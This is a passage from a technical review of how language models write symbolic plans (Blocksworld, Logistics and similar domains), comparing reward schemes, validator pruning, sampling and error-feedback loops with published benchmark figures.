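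They also checked whether the model gave every possible next action a higher probability than every impossible one. The result depended heavily on the training plans, which were either optimal plans, random walks through the state space, or random walks that never returned to an earlier state. All three kinds of model reached the goal in at least 97% of familiar Blocksworld tasks. The researchers then gave them tasks with more blocks than in training:

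| Training plans | Possible actions always ranked higher, familiar tasks | Executable, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Executable, 10 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 72% | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Random walks, no returns | 36% | 53% | 53% | 4% | 0% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 64% | 59% | 10% | 6% |

The models trained on random walks were the best at separating possible from impossible actions on familiar tasks. On larger tasks, most of their plans were executable but none reached the goal. Emami and colleagues describe random walks of only two to five actions, so these models may have learned to stop early, which would also make their plans look more executable. The low ranking score of the models trained only on optimal plans isn't necessarily a fault, because that training does little to make a model rank a possible but useless action above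 an impossible one.

Armony and colleagues judge state tracking from the plans alone and find "no clear evidence" of it, even in models from 2026. They point out that most invalid plans fail at the first action. But nothing has changed before the first action, so a model that gets it wrong has misread the initial state or the rules, not lost track of its own changes. Some of their other results suggest that the best models do track which actions are possible. On Satellite tasks, 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans were executable, although only 39% were valid.

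### Spotting a wrong step without repairing it

Huang and colleagues tested whether the versions of their model trained with marked mistakes could detect wrong actions. They cut off plans immediately after a right or wrong action and compared the probability of the "try again" marker with that of a new line, which would signal that the action was accepted.

The best version flagged wrong actions with a precision of 90.5% and a recall of 99.2%. In the usual sense of these terms, about nine in ten of the actions it flagged were wrong, and it flagged nearly all the wrong ones, though the paper's description of how they were counted is not entirely consistent. Yet this training did not produce more valid plans on the long tests.

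The probe was easier than finding mistakes in practice. Each wrong action was a later action from the correct plan, inserted too early, as in training. Such an action can be possible when it occurs, so flagging it doesn't necessarily require the model to check preconditions. The model's own mistakes may look quite different from these inserted ones.

One of its Blocksworld plans illustrates this. The model correctly took the blue block off the black one and put it down. It should then have moved the black block, but it tried to take the blue block off the yellow one, although the blue block wasn't there. It wrote and flagged this action twice. After two other failed attempts, it wrote the same impossible action a third time and accepted it. Huang and colleagues note that the plan never moves the green block and suggest that the model had misread the initial state. The marker prompted the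 model to try something else but gave no hint about what was wrong.

### Checking a plan and writing one

Sarrof and colleagues cite two studies that give little support to the idea that language models can improve their plans by checking them. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that language models were better at verifying plans than at writing them in one domain, but not good at either. In 2025, Stechly and colleagues found that models struggled to verify their own plans. Checking a plan is far easier than finding one for conventional algorithms, but Stechly and colleagues warned against assuming that a problem that is easier for algorithms must be easier for a transformer. In the agent experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a critic based on the same model likewise prevented few impossible actions.

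These results may not apply to current reasoning models. A model that writes down the state after each action can check the next action against the latest written state instead of searching the whole plan for the last relevant change. The negative theorems don't rule this out, since they assume the model writes no intermediate steps. But the written state has to be correct, and a model that misreads the initial state will check every later action against the wrong facts.

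Being able to check plans perfectly isn't enough to find a valid one. If four actions are possible at every step, there are more than a trillion different plans with 20 actions, and rejecting the bad ones one at a time could take far too long. A model can also write valid plans without being able to check plans in general. For example, a model that solves Blocksworld tasks by first putting every block on the table may still be unable to tell whether someone else's shorter plan works.

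## Training and feedback that help plans pass both tests

A validator's verdicts can help a language model write better plans. Researchers use them to reward the model during training, to discard bad continuations while it writes, and to tell it afterwards what went wrong. Most of the studies report only the share of valid plans, so working out whether executability or goal satisfaction improved takes some arithmetic, and sometimes the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

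### Rewarding valid plans

In supervised training, a model learns to imitate correct plans. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own plans, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The obvious reward is 1 for a valid plan and 0 for any other. This reward is *sparse*, meaning that a model that rarely succeeds almost always receives 0. Many training methods work by comparing several plans for the same task. If each plan has a 1% chance of being valid and the model writes three per task, all three fail on about 97% of tasks, and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

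A reward for executability alone would be less sparse, but a model could earn the full reward with an empty plan or, if plans had a minimum length, with a few harmless actions.

Huang and colleagues chose a compromise. A valid plan gets 1, and any other plan gets partial credit for resembling a reference plan:

reward = length of the longest run of actions shared with the reference ÷ length of the reference

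A run is a series of consecutive actions in the same order. In the van's task, the reference would be "load, drive straight to B, unload". Here is what the formula gives for four invalid plans:

| Plan | Fault | Longest shared run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load, drive to A, drive to B, unload | too little fuel at the end | 1 | 0.33 |
| Drive straight to B, unload | unloading is impossible | 2 | 0.67 |
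| Load, drive straight to B | parcel still in the van | 2 | 0.67 |
| Load, drive straight to B, unload, load again | parcel back in the van | 3 | 1 |

A plan with an impossible action and an unfinished plan both get a reward of 0.67, so the reward doesn't show which test a plan failed. Taken literally, the formula also gives the last plan the same reward as a valid one, because it doesn't penalize extra actions.

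The partial credit favours one route to the goal. Suppose the van has to deliver parcels P and Q, and the reference is "load P, load Q, drive, unload P, unload Q". A plan that follows this order but omits "unload Q" gets 0.8. The plan "load Q, load P, drive, unload Q" gets 0.2, although it too is one action short of a valid plan.

Huang and colleagues trained their model further with this reward, using a tenth of the long tasks:

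| Tests | Model | E | G | V | V/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | before | 42.3% | 64.5% | 34.8% | 82% |
| Long | after | 51.3% | 73.5% | 41.5% | 81% |
| Unseen domains | before | 20.1% | 63.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Unseen domains | after | 23.0% | 53.5% | 12.5% | 54% |

(The paper's text gives E after training as 53.6%, which doesn't match its own results table.)

On the long tests, more plans were executable, and about the same share of those reached the goal as before. On the unseen domains, executability barely changed, but more than half of the executable plans now reached the goal, where none had before. This gave about 50 valid plans for 400 tasks. The same training therefore seems to have improved executability on the long tests and goal satisfaction on the unseen domains.

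The gain on the long tests might have come from practice on long tasks, whatever the training method, because the model had seen no plan longer than 16 actions before this training. Huang and colleagues made the right comparison, with supervised training on the same tasks, but they show the result only in a graph, without giving numbers. They rank reinforcement learning as the most effective of the strategies they tried.

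### Taking the reward from VAL

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, did without a reference plan and based the reward on VAL's verdict:

| Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid | 1 |
| Runs but misses the goal | 0.1 |
| Malformed | 0 |
| Contains an impossible action | −0.1 |

Any route to the goal now earns the full reward. But on hard tasks, this scheme can favour safe actions over attempts to reach the goal. Suppose a serious attempt has probability p of being valid and otherwise contains an impossible action. Its average reward is p − 0.1(1 − p). A few harmless actions reliably earn 0.1, so the serious attempt earns more on average only if p is above 2/11, or about 18%.

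Belcamino and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to plan in ten domains from the 2023 planning competition. They began with one pass of supervised training because the reward would have been extremely sparse if reinforcement learning had started from the original model. After the supervised pass, 51.9% of the model's plans were valid. Half a pass of reinforcement learning raised the figure to 80.1%, and after a full pass it was 78.1%.

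Whether that beats supervised training depends on the plan format used for the comparison. Three supervised passes gave 82.9% with plans in VAL's ordinary format, but only 72.2% with plans in the more compact format that the reinforcement-learning model used.

The reinforcement-learning model's advantage over the compact supervised model's 72.2% comes mostly from Blocksworld, where it scored 92% and the supervised model scored 4%. Averaged over the other nine domains, the supervised model was slightly ahead, at 79.8% to 76.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Blocksworld scores were erratic. In the ordinary format, they went from 96% to 50% to 90% over three supervised passes. Reinforcement learning also took about five times as long per pass.

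Belcamino and colleagues then tested the model on two domains it had not trained on, Rover and Briefcase, with 250 tasks each. Every version of the model scored zero. The researchers read the plans and found few impossible actions, but the plans mostly looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The cautious reward can't explain this, since the supervised versions did the same thing. The researchers describe these failures but don't count them. The failures resemble those of Huang and colleagues' state-tracking model, which wrote only executable plans for unfamiliar domains and never reached a goal.

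### PDDL-Instruct

In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) used VAL to correct a model's reasoning as well as its plans. Their method, PDDL-Instruct, has two phases. In phase 1, the model trains on correct plans and deliberately flawed ones, each with an explanation of why it works or fails. In phase 2, the model writes each plan as a chain of states and actions, VAL checks every step, and the model trains on the results. This cycle repeats up to 10 or 15 times.

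Each cycle trains the reasoning first. For every step, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = number of facts wrong in the written state + 0.1 × penalty

The penalty is 1 for a failed precondition or a wrongly applied effect and 1.5 for a missed goal. The model then trains on whether the whole plan was valid. The higher penalty for missed goals, apparently meant to strengthen the goal test, adds only 0.05 to the loss, while a single wrong fact adds 1.

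Verma and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 tasks per domain, with no feedback from VAL during the test. These are the shares of valid plans for Llama-3-8B:

| Training | Blocksworld | Obfuscated Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| Phase 1 only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Both phases, pass-or-fail feedback | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both phases, detailed feedback | 94% | 64% | 79% |

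Detailed feedback helped most with obfuscated names, where it added 15 points. The two kinds of feedback are more similar than you would expect from their labels. In the sample prompts, even the pass-or-fail version includes VAL's log, which names the action that failed. The detailed version adds the missing fact, with advice such as "Set (holding a) to true", and an explanation of each step. So the experiment mostly measures how much a model improves when it is told why an action failed as well as which one failed.

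Verma and colleagues report only validity before and after training, so the results don't show which test the plans got better at passing. They do sort the failures that remained after training with detailed feedback. In each domain, between a quarter and a third of these were missed goals, and the rest were failed preconditions, wrongly applied effects and invalid sequences. A wrongly applied effect is an error in the state the model writes out, and a plan can be valid despite one, so these categories don't correspond exactly to the two tests.

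The paper describes the test domains as unseen, but its sample training prompts are Blocksworld tasks. At least the Blocksworld score is therefore for a familiar domain, and it is uncertain how much the method helps in new ones.

### Sampling several plans

The simplest use of a validator requires no training. The model writes several plans for a task, and the validator picks a valid one if there is one. With five plans per task, Huang and colleagues' original model solved 49.0% of the long tasks instead of 34.8%.

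If every plan had an independent 34.8% chance of being valid, at least one of five would be valid for 88% of tasks, which is much higher than the actual share. The failures must be concentrated in tasks that the model almost never solves, and more samples will help little with those.

On long tasks, the model trained with reinforcement learning led the original model by about seven percentage points when each wrote one plan, but by only about three when each wrote five. The trained model's own success rate rose from 41.5% with one plan to 52.0% with five. On the unseen domains, the original model solved 12.2% of tasks with five plans, almost the same as the trained model's 12.5% with one. The training may mainly have made the model more likely to write, on its first try, valid plans that it could already write occasionally.

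These figures also measure only validity. Because the validator accepts only valid plans, sampling can make up for either kind of failure, as long as the model sometimes avoids it.

### Pruning impossible actions

A validator can also check a plan before it is finished. In *Enhancing GPT-based Planning Policies by Model-based Plan Validation*, Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues added a validator to PlanGPT, a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on planning tasks, separately for each domain. PlanGPT generates plans by *beam search*, keeping the ten most probable unfinished plans at every step and extending all of them. Each time an unfinished plan gains a complete new action, the validator checks it. If the action is impossible, its probability becomes zero and the search drops the plan.

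The validator also checks whether the goal already holds, and if it does, the program stops and returns the plan. This is safe because the plan ends there, so no later action can undo the goal.

The method needs beam search because a program that develops only one plan has no alternative when the validator rejects an action. Even ten plans may all run into impossible actions or reach a state where no action is possible.

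No plan with an impossible action survived, and the share of valid plans rose in all eight domains that Rossetti and colleagues tested. In three of the harder ones, the failures changed as follows (the arrows run from ordinary to validated beam search):

| Domain | Valid | Impossible action | Ran but missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 91.0% → 97.3% | 8% → 0% | 1% → 3% |
| Driverlog | 80.4% → 87.8% | 4% → 0% | 15% → 12% |
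| Logistics | 63.7% → 79.5% | 19% → 0% | 17% → 20.5% |

In Logistics, plans that missed the goal rose from 1,126 to 1,360, and in Depots from 75 to 189. These increases may not reflect a new weakness, because when the validator removes an impossible action, the model continues with a possible one, and some of the resulting plans miss the goal. In Logistics, pruning eliminated about 1,280 plans with impossible actions. Valid plans rose by 1,049 and plans that missed the goal by 234, so roughly four out of five of the additional executable plans were valid.

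PlanGPT had already learned its domains well, which probably explains why so many of the rescued plans reached the goal. Pruning impossible actions could do little for Belcamino and colleagues' models on unfamiliar domains, because their plans rarely contained any. It also would not stop the van from taking the detour through A, because every drive on that route is possible.

Pruning adds only four to five seconds to a generation time of ten to twenty seconds. But it requires control over the model's next-token probabilities, which companies that offer models as an online service don't usually give their customers.

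### Sending the errors back

With any model, one can return the validator's findings and ask for a new plan. Valmeekam and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-4 and VAL. They took 50 tasks per domain that GPT-4 had failed and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback:

| Domain | Solved after feedback | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 35 of 50 | 3.3 |
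| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 5 of 50 | 7.0 |

Kambhampati and colleagues later described this as an improvement to 82% in Blocksworld, but that figure covers only tasks that GPT-4 had already failed. GPT-4 had solved 34.3% of all the tasks at the first attempt, so if the 50 failures were typical, its overall rate with feedback would be about 88%. The same calculation gives 74% for Logistics.

The experiment had no control condition in which GPT-4 received only the message that its plan was wrong, so some of the improvement may come from having up to 15 more attempts, regardless of what the feedback said.

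Kambhampati and colleagues developed the idea into a general design called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics examines it. Critics that check correctness, such as VAL, must be reliable programs, while a language model may judge style. A controller combines the criticisms into the next prompt. The criticism can be just "No, try again", one error, a list of all errors, or a suggested change to the plan.

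Every plan this loop returns is valid according to the critics' model of the task, but the loop finds a plan only if the language model eventually generates a valid one. On a travel-planning benchmark, the loop did about six times as well as earlier prompting methods within ten rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo had started at 0.7%, so a sixfold improvement would bring it to only about 4%.

More recently, researchers have tried to make the message more useful. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, a 2026 paper, describes a failure in a text adventure game. The model's plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. One version of the feedback showed only where the failure was. Another also listed the 12 commands that were possible at that point, including taking the spork from "type 4 chest", the chest's full name in the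 game. With this list, the model's next plan reached the goal.

The validator can produce such a list because it has a record of the state in which the action failed. *GAVEL* (2026), a planning system for household robots, makes some repairs itself. If a robot can't grasp an object because it is too far away, the program inserts a movement to the object. If the object is in a closed container, the program inserts a movement to the container and an action to open it. It returns the problem to the language model only when no such edit is available. The program also records which plans it has already tried, so its repairs can't loop.

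### Why a missed goal is harder to repair

Written in the style of Valmeekam and colleagues' messages, the feedback for two of the invalid van plans would be:

```
Plan without loading:
  Step 2, "unload the parcel at B", has an unmet precondition:
  the parcel is in the van.

Detour plan:
  Unmet goal condition:
  the van has at least 2 litres of fuel.
```

The message about the plan that omits loading identifies a step and a fact. Only loading the parcel at the depot would make that fact true.

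The message about the detour plan doesn't identify any step, because every step worked. Adding actions can't restore the fuel, so the model has to infer that it should replace two drives with one. VAL's repair advice would show the size of the fuel shortfall but not which steps caused it.

A more helpful message would list the fuel after each step (10, 6, 1 and 1). It could also identify the drive to A as the step that made the goal unreachable. A planner could find this step by checking whether the goal is still achievable from each state in the trace. But anyone with such a planner could use it to produce a plan instead.

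In the worst case, repairing either a missing precondition or an unmet goal is as hard as planning itself. In practice, adding one action often fixes a missing precondition, whereas an unmet goal may require a series of actions or a different plan from the start.

There are exceptions in both directions. The earlier delivery plan without a return trip misses its goal, but needs only one more drive to reach it. In one Blocksworld attempt, GPT-4's next plan was valid after VAL reported two unmet goal conditions.

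However, the mistake that makes a precondition fail can be in an earlier part of the plan. Valmeekam and colleagues reproduce an obfuscated task that, translated back into blocks, starts with A on B and D on C, and the goal is to have C on A. GPT-4 moved A to the table and put B on top of it. It then moved D off C, put it down, picked up C and tried to stack it on A. VAL reported that A was not clear at step 8. The last four actions were a valid plan on their own, so GPT-4 only had to delete the first four, but it declared the task impossible. VAL treated this answer as a plan that didn't meet the goal and reported the missing condition. GPT-4 repeated that the task was impossible in every remaining round.

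### Choosing a remedy

A classical planner is usually the best remedy for both failures if correct PDDL files exist and it can solve the tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that it can be orders of magnitude more efficient than a loop around a language model. The model's plan may still be a useful starting point. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's Blocksworld plans to LPG, the planner that repairs flawed plans, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan. In Logistics, it needed 51.3 instead of 77.5. With obfuscated names, starting from GPT-4's plans did not reduce the number of search steps.

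Where the language model has to write the plan, the choice depends on how its plans usually fail:

| Usual failure | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Malformed actions | Return the exact error, with the permitted names and format |
| Impossible actions | Prune them during generation, or return the step and the missing fact |
| Plans that stop too early | Return the unmet goal conditions and ask for a continuation from the final state |
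| Plans that take a wrong turn | Sample new plans from the start, or return the state after every step |
| Plans that wander in an unfamiliar domain | Use a planner, since extra training has helped little so far |

Retries need a limit. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a guide to combining language models with rules, recommends setting a fixed maximum, stopping as soon as the model repeats itself, and then passing the problem to a person or a stronger model. Following this advice would have ended GPT-4's attempts at the obfuscated task several rounds earlier.
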